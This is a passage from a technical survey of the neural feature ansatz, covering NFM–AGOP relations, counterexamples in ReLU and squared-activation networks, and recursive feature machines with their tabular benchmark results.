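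Such relations could arise from FACT, which makes WᵀW proportional to the average of ahᵀ, a product that mixes activity and loss gradients. If a were the same multiple of h for every example, the three input-side matrices, WᵀW and the averages of hhᵀ and aaᵀ, would be proportional to one another. Ziyin and colleagues argue for the relations without this assumption, from a balance between weight decay, which shrinks the representations, and SGD noise, which spreads them out.

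Their theorem considers training on one new example at a time, with step size η and

ΔW = η(bhᵀ − λW).

It assumes that ‖h‖ and ‖b‖ are about the same for every example, and that the relevant averages have stopped changing. At a local minimum, the average of ΔW is zero as well. The relation between loss gradients and weights on the output side then follows in three steps:

1. One update changes WWᵀ by ΔW · Wᵀ + W · ΔWᵀ + ΔW · ΔWᵀ. The first two terms average to zero, so if WWᵀ is stable on average, the average of ΔW · ΔWᵀ must be zero too.
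2. Expanding that product, and using the output-side version of FACT for the mixed terms, gives

average of ‖h‖²bbᵀ = λ²WWᵀ.

3. If ‖h‖ is constant, the average of bbᵀ is proportional to WWᵀ.

The conditions are very demanding because the average of ΔW · ΔWᵀ can be zero only if every update is zero. With one example per update, this means bhᵀ = λW for every example, so W has rank one and responds to a single direction. The relations then hold trivially, as in the early proofs of the ansatz. Ziyin and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions together leave no variance in the updates and that SGD does not generally reach such a state. They regard this as the main reason the hypothesis fails in many layers. Without the assumption of a local minimum, the theorem gives only a weaker result, in which the average of zzᵀ is a weighted sum of WWᵀ and the average of bbᵀ.

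Even apart from the proof, the six relations can hold together only in a layer that discards some directions and scales the rest equally. Since z = Wh, if the average of hhᵀ is proportional to WᵀW, then the average of zzᵀ is proportional to (WWᵀ)². If that average is also proportional to WWᵀ, all the non-zero eigenvalues of WWᵀ must be equal. The layer diag(2, 1), for example, cannot satisfy the hypothesis. In layers that do, the exponent of the ansatz makes no difference, because every positive power of a matrix whose non-zero eigenvalues are all equal is proportional to the matrix itself.

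Ziyin and colleagues derive power laws for layers that fall short of this. If one relation holds on each side, all the matrices on a side are powers of one another, at least within a common subspace. For example, suppose the average of hhᵀ is proportional to WᵀW, and the averages of zzᵀ and bbᵀ are proportional. Then the average of bbᵀ is proportional to (WWᵀ)², and because a = Wᵀb, the average of aaᵀ is proportional to (WᵀW)³. The predicted exponents lie between −1 and 3. Different layers of one network can follow different laws, and the theory does not predict which law a layer will follow, so the framework is flexible but harder to refute.

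The experiments support the relations in some layers more than others. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, all six held well in the last two layers, which are fully connected. The correlations passed 0.7 early in training and kept rising. In fully connected networks, stronger weight decay always improved the alignment, and later layers were better aligned than earlier ones. When Ziyin and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 without labels, activity and loss gradients agreed well in the fully connected layers but less well in the convolutional ones.

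Ziyin and colleagues also trained a transformer with 100 million parameters on web text. The activity of its attention heads correlated with the loss gradients more strongly than the baseline of about 0.14 for random matrices of similar rank. The eigenvalues of the two matrices followed power laws with exponent 3 in the first layer, 2 in the second and 1 in the later ones. This test did not include the weights, so it supports the broader hypothesis but does not test the part closest to the ansatz. The correlations also depend on how the vectors were prepared. Ziyin and colleagues scaled every vector to length 1 and subtracted the mean, after pilot experiments showed that this gave the strongest alignment.

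### Gradients of the loss instead of the output

One of the six relations is almost the ansatz itself:

WᵀW ∝ (1/n) Σₚ aₚaₚᵀ.

The equivariant neural feature ansatz (eNFA) of Ziyin and colleagues uses gradients of the loss where the AGOP uses gradients of the output. For a network with one output and squared error, the loss gradient a is the output gradient multiplied by the remaining error, up to a constant, so the matrix on the right is an AGOP that weights each example by its squared error. Take two examples with output gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) and errors 0.1 and 0.01. The AGOP weights the two directions equally, but the loss-gradient matrix gives the first a hundred times as much weight as the second.

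For a network with several outputs, the matrices agree if the errors have the same average size in every output, are uncorrelated between outputs, and do not depend on the Jacobian. Ziyin and colleagues found that the errors of standard image classifiers nearly meet the first two conditions at the end of training.

Their argument for preferring loss gradients is that the AGOP depends on the units of the network's outputs. Suppose we multiply the outputs by a fixed invertible matrix Z and change the loss function to undo the multiplication before comparing outputs with labels. Training then produces the same weights and loss gradients, but a different AGOP. In the example where both layers are diag(2, 1), choosing Z = diag(1, 4) changes the Jacobian from diag(4, 1) to diag(4, 4). The AGOP becomes diag(16, 16), and no power of it is proportional to the NFM, which is still diag(4, 1). Whether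 the ansatz holds thus depends on a convention that has no effect on learning. For a network with one output, Z is a single number and only changes the constant of proportionality.

This is a good reason to doubt that the original ansatz is an exact law for networks with several outputs, but it does not show that the loss-gradient version describes trained networks better. Ziyin and colleagues' theory predicts that the loss-gradient version holds even when weight decay is weak, while some of the other relations need strong decay or very long training. Their experiments with six-layer fully connected networks agreed with this prediction. But in the networks that Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the loss-gradient matrix generally matched the NFM less closely than FACT did.

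## Networks and data for which the ansatz fails

The exact relation between the NFM and the AGOP in deep linear networks does not extend to nonlinear ones. It can fail because of the form of the target function or where the data lie.

### A ReLU network with two neurons

Tansley and colleagues give a counterexample with the target

f(x) = max(x₁, 0) + max(x₂, 0)

and inputs that fall in each quadrant of the plane equally often. A ReLU network with two hidden neurons, whose weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), computes this function exactly if both output weights are 1. Its NFM is the identity matrix. The function has creases along the lines x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, and a ReLU neuron without a bias term produces a crease only where its weighted input is zero. Each neuron must therefore respond to a single coordinate, so no other two-neuron network computes the function, apart from rescaled versions of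 this one.

The gradient's first entry is 1 when x₁ is positive and 0 otherwise, and the second entry does the same for x₂. Each entry is 1 for half of the inputs, and both are 1 for a quarter of them. For a large sample, the AGOP is therefore

```
1/2  1/4
1/4  1/2
```

The AGOP has eigenvalues 3/4 along (1, 1) and 1/4 along (1, −1). Raising it to a positive power α makes their ratio 3^α, which is greater than 1, whereas the NFM's eigenvalues are equal. Rescaling the neurons cannot make the NFM proportional to a positive power of the AGOP, because the NFM remains diagonal and every such power has non-zero off-diagonal entries. Those entries arise because both slopes are positive on average, although no neuron combines the two coordinates.

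The mismatch is small by the usual measure, the cosine between the NFM and the AGOP, which is 0.89 and rises to 0.97 with an exponent of 1/2. Such values in a trained network would be counted as evidence for the ansatz. So the example rules out exact proportionality as a general law, but not the looser claim that the matrices are highly correlated.

Adding a third neuron with weights (1, 1) and output weight 0 leaves the function unchanged, but the NFM becomes

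```
2  1
1  2
```

which is four times the AGOP. The ansatz now holds exactly, with exponent 1, because of a neuron that contributes nothing to the output. As with the earlier one-neuron and three-neuron networks, the function alone does not determine whether the ansatz holds. Nor does the extra neuron suggest that wider networks would satisfy the ansatz after training. With weight decay, removing the neuron lowers the penalty and leaves the loss unchanged, so no network that minimises their sum contains it.

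Tansley and colleagues found a weaker form of agreement in ordinary ReLU networks with two to five layers. The targets depended on 5 of 20 input directions, and the strengths σᵢ of the first-layer weights showed the same low-dimensional structure at every depth. This structure was clearer with 8,192 training points than with 2,048.

### Data concentrated at one point

Boix-Adsera and colleagues constructed a case in which even the cosine is close to zero. The network has one hidden layer with the squaring function as φ, and the target is

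f(x) = τx₁x₂ + x₃x₄,

where τ is a small positive number. Almost every input is the same point, (1, 1, 0, 0). With a small probability p, the input is instead random, and each of its four coordinates is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability.

The target's gradient is (τx₂, τx₁, x₄, x₃), which equals (τ, τ, 0, 0) at the common point. If p is small enough, nearly all of the AGOP comes from this point and involves only x₁ and x₂.

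The weights show the opposite preference. Weak weight decay favours the smallest weights that compute the target, and for the squaring function one can calculate these exactly. Write the target as xᵀQx, with Q a symmetric matrix. The cheapest network has one neuron for each eigenvector of Q, and an eigenvalue q gives that neuron's incoming weights a squared length of |q|^(2/3). The eigenvalues are ±τ/2 for the first two coordinates and ±1/2 for the last two. With τ = 0.02, this gives

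NFM = diag(0.046, 0.046, 0.63, 0.63),

so the layer amplifies x₃ and x₄ most.

This result does not depend on the probability p because, as long as the random inputs are frequent enough, relative to the weight decay, for the network to fit them, the size of the weights depends on the function and not on how often each input occurs. The AGOP is an average over the inputs, so it does depend on p. In the factorisation AGOP = WᵀKW, K is almost zero for the patterns that the layer produces most strongly, because the neurons for x₃ and x₄ receive the value 0 at the common point, and the squaring function has slope 0 there.

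Boix-Adsera and colleagues prove that, for any fixed exponent on the AGOP, its cosine with the NFM can be made arbitrarily small at every minimum of the regularised loss by choosing p, τ and the weight decay. They also trained a network with ten hidden neurons for a million steps of Adam, with τ = 0.02 and both p and the weight decay set to 10⁻⁵. The AGOP's cosine with the NFM was below 0.068, while the cosine for FACT, the formula that holds at any stationary point with weight decay, was 0.994. FACT's entries for x₃ and x₄ can come only from the random inputs, where the remaining errors balance the penalty on the large weights.

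They describe the data as chosen "adversarially" and the training setting as "degenerate". One can check how extreme the data must be by calculating the cosine for other values of p, with τ = 0.02 and the smallest weights that compute the target:

| Probability of a random input (p) | Cosine between NFM and AGOP |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.08 |
| 0.0001 | 0.33 |
| 0.001 | 0.84 |
| 0.01 | 0.86 |

An input contributes to the AGOP in proportion to its frequency times its squared slope. The random inputs have slopes about 1/τ times as large as the common point, so they dominate once p is well above τ², or 0.0004. A severe failure thus requires a part of the function that needs large weights but has a visible slope on only a tiny fraction of the data. At p = 0.00001, a training set of 50,000 examples would probably contain no random inputs, and the network could not learn the x₃x₄ term from it.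 Real data contain rare cases that matter, but the imbalance would have to be very large to have this effect. The exponent also matters, since using 1/2 instead of 1 at p = 0.00001 raises the calculated cosine from 0.08 to 0.24.

Even with frequent random inputs, the cosine stays near 0.86. The remaining gap has the same cause as in the ReLU example. The slopes for x₃ and x₄ are positive on average, which creates off-diagonal entries in the AGOP that the NFM lacks.

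Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala built a data set to lower the centred correlation, and it relies on a similar imbalance between the examples that dominate K and those that shape the weights.

### Agreement with the target's gradients

If the ansatz holds, the first-layer weights reflect the network's own AGOP, which may not resemble the target's EGOP. Tansley and colleagues show that even if the two matched exactly, the network's predictions could be inaccurate. Adding a constant c to the target f leaves every gradient unchanged, so a network that computes f(x) + c has the right AGOP and an error of c everywhere. Correcting the average output would fix this error, but it would not fix a reversed sign, which also leaves the AGOP unchanged because (−g)(−g)ᵀ = ggᵀ for every gradient g. If a target varies in only one direction, every non-constant function that varies only in that direction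 has an AGOP proportional to the target's EGOP.

Conversely, a network can predict well with an AGOP that is almost entirely wrong. The second example is the target

f(x) = cos(n²x₁)/n + x₂,

with x₁ spread evenly between −π and π. A network that ignores the ripple and outputs x₂ is never off by more than 1/n. But the ripple's slope reaches n, so the EGOP is diag(n²/2, 1), while the network's AGOP is diag(0, 1). For n = 10, the error is at most 0.1 and the cosine between the two matrices is 0.02.

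Gradients thus give fast, shallow variation much more weight than squared error does. Few natural targets have a ripple like this one, but a fitted model can have small, rapid fluctuations, for example from fitting noise, and these would distort its AGOP in the same way. Tansley and colleagues conclude that neither the ansatz nor generalisation obviously implies the other. This is compatible with the earlier results of Zhu and colleagues and of Kumar, in which a model's AGOP revealed the relevant directions while its predictions were still poor.

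### Sharing eigenvectors without a fixed exponent

Nyström's weaker condition requires only that the NFM and the AGOP share eigenvectors. The ReLU counterexample satisfies it because its NFM is the identity matrix, for which every direction is an eigenvector. The network with squared activations very nearly satisfies it too, despite a cosine near zero, because its NFM weights x₁ and x₂ equally and its AGOP hardly mixes them with x₃ and x₄.

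What the framework adds is an account of where a mismatch comes from. Call the slope of φ at a neuron its gate, which for ReLU is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 otherwise. The difference K · WWᵀ − WWᵀ · K, which determines the commutator of the NFM and the AGOP, is then exactly the sum of four terms:

- **Transport:** the chain rule carries back any mismatch from the next layer.
- **Imbalance:** WₗWₗᵀ differs from Wₗ₊₁ᵀWₗ₊₁.
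- **Fluctuation:** the gradient outer product at the next layer varies from input to input around its average.
- **Gates:** neurons with overlapping weights are active on different inputs.

All four terms are zero in a balanced linear network, but in a nonlinear network they can be large and still cancel. One of Nyström's examples has two ReLU neurons with weights (1, 0) and (1, 1), output weights of about 0.693 and 1, and standard normal inputs. The imbalance and gate terms are non-zero but exactly opposite, so the NFM and the AGOP share eigenvectors. Their eigenvalues also come in the same order, and since there are only two, this is enough for some exponent, here about 0.48, to fit exactly. The ansatz therefore holds, but a slightly different output weight would break it.

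It might seem that training should remove these mismatches as the network improves. Nyström gives a simple case in which the gate mismatch grows while the loss falls. Two ReLU neurons of equal length start almost at right angles and rotate symmetrically towards the single direction on which the target depends. For an angle θ between them, in radians, the average squared size of the gate mismatch is

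(2/π) θ cos²θ.

This is zero at a right angle, where the weights do not overlap, and zero again when the neurons coincide and are always active together. In between, it rises to about 0.26 at an angle of 37 degrees. The loss decreases throughout. The NFM and the AGOP nevertheless always share eigenvectors, because the neurons' symmetry makes the gate mismatches cancel in the average over inputs.

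A more general obstacle is that the loss depends only on the network's outputs, while the mismatch depends on its weights. To guarantee that the mismatch disappears along with the loss, Nyström has to assume that the mismatch is zero for all nearby weights that minimise the loss. That assumption fails for the ReLU counterexample, since doubling one neuron's incoming weights and halving its output weight preserves the perfect fit but makes the commutator non-zero. An alternative is to assume that training directly damps the mismatch. Nyström verifies this for a small linear network with a target of zero, but presents it only as a check that the assumptions are consistent, not as evidence that such damping is common.

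The earlier finding that a thousandfold fall in training error did not reduce the gate mismatch came from ReLU networks with two, four or six hidden layers of 32 neurons, fitted to 256 points with two input coordinates. Nyström compared the networks when their losses had fallen by the same factor, so that differences in training speed would not affect the result. Among networks with four hidden layers, wider ones had a smaller mismatch between the NFM and the AGOP but not a smaller gate mismatch. The cancellation in the inner layers was mainly between transport and imbalance, and it also appeared when the networks predicted the strength of concrete and the heating load of buildings. The networks were small and trained without weight decay, which can reduce imbalance, so large models may not show the same cancellation.

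### Subspaces of adjacent layers

A still weaker notion of alignment ignores how strongly a layer amplifies each direction. In *Flag Varieties*, Xiao, Sui and Ruan (2026) compare the space of patterns that one layer can produce with the space of patterns that the next layer responds to. They distinguish cases where one space contains the other, where the two spaces are the same, and where their individual directions also match one by one. The flag in the title is a nested sequence of such spaces.

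Xiao and colleagues prove that the dimension of two spaces' intersection is the only measure of their relation that stays the same under every invertible change of coordinates between the layers. By this standard, the cosine between the NFM and the AGOP is not intrinsic to a network. But the standard is so strict that it treats two lines one degree apart the same as two perpendicular lines, because both pairs meet only at the origin. A ReLU network also does not allow most of these changes, because φ acts on each neuron separately.

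Their result about training concerns a linear output layer on fixed features. No example gives a gradient to the part of the layer's weights outside the span of the features, so weight decay of strength λ shrinks that part by the factor e^(−λt) over training time t. They did not test this rate in experiments.

For nonlinear networks, they argue that activation functions generally prevent the directions from matching one by one, and they measure the obstruction with another commutator, which compares the average squared gates with the space that the features span. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, this commutator was 1.22 for ten ReLU layers and 1.46 for fifty. It was zero by definition for fifty linear layers, because all the gates of a linear layer equal 1.

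Xiao and colleagues do not compute the AGOP, so these results do not test the ansatz. Agreement between subspaces also does not imply the ansatz. For example, the earlier unbalanced layers diag(1, 2) and diag(4, 1/2) both span the whole plane, so their subspaces coincide even though the NFM and the AGOP match poorly.

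## Recursive feature machines

A recursive feature machine (RFM) uses the AGOP to learn features, whether or not the ansatz holds for neural networks. It fits a predictor, usually a kernel machine, and computes that predictor's AGOP. It then uses the AGOP to change the distances between inputs, and fits again. The structure-adaptive method of 2001 does much the same with local linear fits.

### The algorithm

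A feature matrix M, with one row and one column per input coordinate, enters the kernel through its distance. For the Laplace kernel,

K_M(x, z) = exp(−γ‖x − z‖_M), where ‖x − z‖_M² = (x − z)ᵀM(x − z).

M starts as the identity matrix, so the first fit uses ordinary distance. Each round then has five steps:

1. Compute K_M for every pair of training inputs and collect the values in an n × n matrix K.
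2. Solve (K + λI)α = y for the coefficients α, where y lists the labels and λ is the ridge parameter. The predictor is f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢK_M(x, x⁽ⁱ⁾).
3. Compute the gradient of f at every training input:

∇f(x) = −γ Σᵢ αᵢ K_M(x, x⁽ⁱ⁾) M(x − x⁽ⁱ⁾) / ‖x − x⁽ⁱ⁾‖_M.

4. Average the outer products of these gradients to obtain the AGOP.
5. Replace M with (AGOP)^s, where s is a positive exponent, and return to step 1.

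In their 2022 preprint, Radhakrishnan and colleagues used no ridge and no exponent (λ = 0 and s = 1). Later descriptions, such as the one in *K-Inverse-RFM*, include the exponent. Boix-Adsera and colleagues built M from FACT instead of the AGOP.

The formula in step 3 is undefined when x is a training input, because the Laplace kernel centered at x has a sharp peak there and therefore no gradient. *xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), a large-scale version of the algorithm, omits each point's own term.

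Every term of the gradient contains M as a factor, so the AGOP has the form MBM, where B is the average outer product of the gradient with M factored out. If M maps a direction to zero, every later AGOP does too, so an RFM cannot recover a direction it has discarded.

The same factorisation explains the effect of the exponent s. If B favours no direction, then with s = 1 the new M is proportional to the square of the old one, so a ratio of 10 between two eigenvalues becomes 100 after one round and 10,000 after two. With s = 1/2, the ratio stays at 10. In a real fit B favours some directions, but a larger exponent still makes early differences between directions compound faster.

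### Bandwidth, ridge and stopping

The bandwidth, 1/γ, is the distance at which the similarity of two inputs falls to about 37%. With a small bandwidth, each training example affects predictions only for nearby inputs. A large bandwidth makes the predictor smoother but can blur real structure. The ridge parameter, λ, determines how closely the predictor fits the training labels. At λ = 0 it normally fits them exactly, including any noise, and the slopes needed to do so enter the AGOP. Both settings affect which features the machine learns as well as how it predicts.

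Published exponents can't always be compared directly because authors place M differently. Beaglehole and colleagues' main formula multiplies the inputs by M directly, so the squared distance contains M². Their usual exponents of 1/4 and 1/2 therefore correspond to s = 1/2 and s = 1 here.

The loop has no natural stopping point, so a common practice is to run up to ten rounds and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out examples. In *On Feature Scaling of Recursive Feature Machines*, Gupta, Mishra and colleagues (2023) experimented on artificial regression data and found that the best M usually came in the third or fourth round, and that continuing to the tenth rarely helped, and then only slightly.

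### A worked example

The linear kernel xᵀMz allows one to follow a round by hand. Take the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), with labels 2 and 1, and no ridge. With M equal to the identity, K is also the identity, so α = (2, 1) and

f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂.

The gradient is (2, 1) at both inputs, and the new M is

```
4  2
2  1
```

This matrix has eigenvalue 5 along (2, 1) and eigenvalue 0 along (1, −2), so after one round M keeps only the direction in which the fitted function varies.

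In the second round, K equals this matrix, which has no inverse, so the formula fails without a ridge but works with any positive λ. As λ approaches zero, the second predictor approaches 2x₁ + x₂, the same as the first. A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so its AGOP contains only its own direction, and further rounds add nothing new. Repetition can help with nonlinear kernels, such as the Laplace kernel, because the gradients of their predictors differ from point to point.

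With a larger ridge, λ = 2, the predictor shrinks each round. The first predictor is 0.33 times 2x₁ + x₂. Its smaller AGOP gives the ridge more effect in the next round, and the factor falls to 0.22, 0.11 and 0.03 over the next three rounds. If M is divided by its largest entry after each round, as xRFM essentially does, the factor is 0.38 in the second round and stays there. Without this step, the units of the labels also matter. Measuring a price in cents instead of dollars multiplies the AGOP by 10,000 and all distances in the next Laplace kernel by 100.

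### Cost

Solving the linear equations for α directly takes on the order of n³ operations, computing the kernel and the gradients takes n²d, and forming the AGOP takes nd². For 10,000 examples with 100 coordinates, these are about 10¹², 10¹⁰ and 10⁸ operations, so solving for α takes up nearly all the computation. Doubling the number of examples multiplies the operations in that step by eight.

Memory is often the tighter limit. The matrix K for 70,000 examples has 4.9 billion entries, or about 20 gigabytes at four bytes each. M has d² entries, which take up negligible memory for most tabular datasets but not for photographs like those in CelebA. Radhakrishnan and colleagues handled their larger datasets with EigenPro, an iterative solver for the linear equations.

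### Agreement with network features and the first tabular results

If networks learn features through the AGOP, an RFM should find similar ones without backpropagation. Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared the leading eigenvector of the RFM's M with that of a trained network's first-layer NFM on twelve CelebA tasks, and found a correlation above 0.99 on each. Some of this agreement may come from the photographs, since the leading eigenvectors also resemble EigenFaces, which do not depend on the task. But the correlation was also high on low-rank polynomials, for which this explanation is less plausible.

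The preprint's practical claim was that RFMs were the best available method for tabular data, meaning tables with one row per example and one column per measurement. Its main test compared 182 models, including 179 from an earlier study by Fernández-Delgado and colleagues, on the same 121 classification tasks used in the experiments on the ansatz. The table's third column gives the share of tasks on which a method reached at least 95% of the best method's accuracy.

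| Method | Average accuracy | Within 95% of the best | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | 85.37% | 85.96% | 17.8 |
| Laplace kernel, fixed | 83.76% | 74.38% | 28.5 |
| Neural tangent kernel, fixed | 82.70% | 68.60% | 33.6 |
| Random forest | 81.96% | 68.60% | 33.5 |
| Support vector machine, Gaussian kernel | 81.81% | 69.75% | 37.5 |
| Neural network | 79.37% | 53.72% | 44.1 |

The random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, was the strongest of the 179 earlier methods. The neural tangent kernel is the fixed kernel that very wide networks approximate.

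The fixed Laplace kernel is the most informative baseline because it is an RFM stopped before its first update of M. It beat the random forest by 1.8 percentage points, and feature learning added another 1.6, so slightly less than half of the RFM's lead over the random forest came from the AGOP. The fixed kernel generally fell behind the RFM on the larger datasets, which is expected if estimating gradients requires a reasonable number of examples. RFMs took 40 minutes to complete all 121 tasks, and neural networks took five hours on the same two graphics processors.

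On a second benchmark, which included regression tasks, RFMs generally outperformed two transformers, a residual network and two tree-based methods. The RFMs used 3,600 hours of computation, compared with 20,000 for the others.

### xRFM

xRFM makes two kinds of change: it adapts the kernel machine to tables, and it divides large datasets with a tree.

The Laplace kernel with ordinary distance gives the same value if one rotates all the inputs together. That is a poor fit for tables, in which each column has its own meaning and rotation would mix, say, age with income. Beaglehole and colleagues therefore search over a wider family of kernels,

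exp(−‖x − z‖ₚ^q / L^q),

where ‖v‖ₚ is the p-th root of Σᵢ|vᵢ|^p and L is the bandwidth. The case p = 2, q = 1 is the Laplace kernel, and for smaller p the axes have a special role. The search also decides whether to use the full AGOP or only its diagonal, which re-weights columns but does not combine them.

The tree works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of the data and fit one round of an RFM to it.
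2. Take the leading eigenvector v of the AGOP and compute v · x for every example.
3. Split the data into two equal halves at the median of these values.
4. Repeat within each half until no group, or leaf, contains more than 60,000 examples, and then train a separate RFM in each leaf.

A new input follows the splits to one leaf, and that leaf's RFM makes the prediction. A single kernel matrix for 500,000 examples would occupy a terabyte. Four levels of splitting give 16 leaves of 31,250 examples, whose matrices take about 4 gigabytes each and are processed one at a time. Training time for n examples grows roughly as n log n.

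The leaves can also learn different features, so xRFM is not limited to a single global matrix. In a synthetic test by Beaglehole and colleagues, the target depended on x₁, x₃ and x₅ if x₀ was positive, and on x₉, x₁₁ and x₁₃ otherwise. xRFM split on x₀ and found the right three coordinates on each side. A single RFM would mark all seven as relevant without separating the two cases. On records of New York taxi rides, the columns that mattered for predicting tips also differed between leaves, with the pickup location important in one leaf and less so in another.

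The main comparison tested recursive feature machines against 31 other methods on TALENT, a collection of 300 tabular datasets. The table gives results for the 100 regression tasks. The error is a geometric mean over datasets, relative to the spread of the labels.

| Method | Average rank | Error |
|---|---|---|
| xRFM | 4.7 | 0.311 |
| TabPFN-v2 | 6.6 | 0.323 |
| CatBoost | 7.8 | 0.336 |
| RealMLP | 8.2 | 0.329 |
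| Laplace kernel, fixed | 12.3 | 0.373 |

CatBoost builds a sequence of decision trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it. RealMLP is a carefully tuned neural network. TabPFN-v2 is a tabular foundation model, a transformer trained in advance on many tables so that it can predict on a new one directly. The benchmark's code gave TabPFN-v2 at most 10,000 examples per dataset, which disadvantaged it on larger tables. xRFM ranked third overall for classification. On the smaller yes-or-no tasks, TabPFN-v2 was well ahead of xRFM, with an average rank of 5.0 against 8.8.

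The tree probably contributed little to these results. Beaglehole and colleagues list only seven TALENT datasets that were large enough to split, all for classification. xRFM had a lower error than the original RFM on five of the seven. Its lead in regression therefore seems to come from the wider choice of kernels and the tuning.

The tree was necessary on 17 larger datasets, with 70,000 to 500,000 examples each. On these, xRFM had the best average improvement over a standard network in regression and the second best in classification. The way it chose the splits made little difference to accuracy. On the seven large regression datasets, the error was 0.344 with splits along the AGOP's leading eigenvector, 0.350 along the first principal component, and 0.341 on the column that a random forest would choose. In all three cases, xRFM averaged the predictions of several nearby leaves, which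 slightly improved accuracy but made prediction slower. Splitting with the AGOP was the fastest option when each input went to a single leaf.

### Later benchmarks

The results are less favourable on TabArena, a benchmark where the competing methods are more thoroughly tuned. TabArena rates methods by Elo, a score from chess that depends on how often one method beats another, and fixes the score of a random forest with default settings at 1,000. Beaglehole and colleagues used a reduced version, TabArena-Lite, in 2025. *TabAbax* (2026), a technical report on a competing model, ranks 99 methods on the full benchmark. Both columns below cover the 13 regression datasets. "Ensembled" means the method combines several of its own tuned versions.

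| Method | TabArena-Lite, 2025 | Full TabArena, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP, tuned and ensembled | 1,721 | 1,670 |
| CatBoost, tuned and ensembled | 1,558 | 1,521 |
| xRFM, tuned and ensembled | 1,563 | 1,495 |
| TabM, tuned and ensembled | 1,529 | 1,476 |
| xRFM, tuned | 1,504 | 1,413 |
| CatBoost, default settings | 1,419 | 1,409 |

An Elo score depends on which methods are being compared, so only differences within a column are meaningful. In the 2026 column, the uncertainty is close to 100 points for several methods, which is too large to rank xRFM against CatBoost or TabM, another neural network. RealMLP's lead over xRFM is larger than the uncertainty.

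xRFM depends heavily on tuning. In a TabArena table in *TFM-Retouche* (2026), it scored 1,029 with default settings and 1,334 when tuned and ensembled, while CatBoost reached 1,343 with default settings. Training took 866 seconds per thousand examples for the tuned xRFM and 7 seconds for the default CatBoost. xRFM does have an advantage over the most accurate neural network in computing time. On the regression part of TabArena-Lite, its tuned and ensembled version trained about 19 times as fast as RealMLP's and predicted about 11 times as fast.

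Beaglehole and colleagues found that the choice of datasets did not explain the gap between xRFM's results on TALENT and TabArena. When they restricted TALENT to the datasets that TabArena also uses, xRFM was still the best method in regression. They suggest that stronger competitors and differences in the tuning procedure could account for the gap.

By 2026, tabular foundation models were ahead. *TabFM* (2026) reports Elo scores of 2,055 for its own model and 1,867 for TabPFN-3 on TabArena's regression datasets. The pool of competitors was different again, so these scores cannot be compared with xRFM's, but given the ranking, the early claims of state-of-the-art results for RFMs almost certainly no longer hold. This does not affect the comparison with the fixed Laplace kernel, which is the one relevant to feature learning.

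### Convolutional RFMs

An ordinary RFM treats an image as a list of unrelated pixels. The 2023 paper that extended the ansatz to convolutional networks also introduced ConvRFM, which uses a kernel that compares images patch by patch. ConvRFM re-weights every patch with the same small matrix M, which it updates using the patch-wise AGOP.

ConvRFM learned edge detectors similar to those in the early layers of convolutional networks. A multilayer version was considerably more accurate than fixed convolutional kernels and could adapt to a signal confined to one part of an image, which those kernels do poorly. The original RFM has no counterpart to a network's later layers. Deep RFM, an extension for general inputs, adds one, as the multilayer ConvRFM does. Researchers have used Deep RFM to study neural collapse.

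### Linear RFMs and sparse solutions

The best-understood version uses a linear predictor. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy proved in 2024 that linear RFMs generalise iteratively reweighted least squares (IRLS), an older algorithm for finding solutions with few non-zero components. The connection is simplest for a diagonal M. With the kernel xᵀMz and no ridge, the fitted predictor is f(x) = w · x, where w is the solution that minimises

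w₁²/M₁₁ + w₂²/M₂₂ + …

among all weights that reproduce the labels. A large entry in M makes it cheap to use that coordinate. The gradient of f is w itself, so the diagonal of the AGOP holds the squares wᵢ², and the next round uses Mᵢᵢ = |wᵢ|^(2s). Each coordinate then contributes wᵢ² divided by the previous value of |wᵢ|^(2s). This is IRLS.

Once w stops changing, it satisfies the same conditions as a minimum of Σ|wᵢ|^(2−2s). For s = 1/2, this is the sum of absolute values, which statisticians commonly minimise to get sparse solutions. For s = 1, it is replaced by the sum of log|wᵢ|, which favours zeros even more strongly.

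With the single example x = (2, 1) and label 2, infinitely many weights fit. The first three rounds give:

| Round | w for s = 1/2 | w for s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.80, 0.40) | (0.80, 0.40) |
| 2 | (0.89, 0.22) | (0.94, 0.12) |
| 3 | (0.94, 0.12) | (0.996, 0.008) |

Both sequences approach (1, 0), which uses one coordinate instead of two. But (0, 2) fits the label just as well and is equally sparse. If (0, 2) were the true solution, the algorithm would eliminate the only relevant coordinate, because the initial fit gave the irrelevant one more weight. Guarantees of recovery therefore require enough examples with sufficient variety.

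The full AGOP would not help here because it equals wwᵀ, which would leave the predictor at (0.80, 0.40), as in the earlier worked example. The full matrix becomes useful when the unknown is itself a matrix W, such as a table of film ratings with most entries missing, and each label is a weighted sum of W's entries. The weights form the input, a matrix A of the same shape as W, and the gradient of the prediction with respect to A is W. The gradient outer product is therefore WᵀW, which can have many non-zero eigenvalues.

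The same argument applies to the singular values σᵢ of W, the strengths in the earlier decomposition of a weight matrix. Re-weighting by (WᵀW)^s favours a small value of Σσᵢ^(2−2s). For s = 1/2 this is the sum of the singular values, a standard substitute for the rank, so the algorithm tends to find matrices with few non-zero singular values.

Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy also built an implementation that handles matrices with millions of missing entries. It is faster than standard IRLS because it avoids computing singular values, and it outperformed deep linear networks at filling in missing entries and at sparse regression. The theory shows how repeated re-weighting by gradients can produce simple solutions, but it covers only linear models, whose gradient does not vary with the input, and so does not apply to the RFMs in the tabular benchmarks.

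Libin Zhu, Damek Davis, Dmitriy Drusvyatskiy and Maryam Fazel analysed a related procedure for nonlinear kernels in *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions* (2025). They showed that the derivatives of a fitted kernel machine can identify the relevant coordinates from relatively few examples, and that repeated re-weighting and refitting efficiently learns polynomials with a hierarchical structure.

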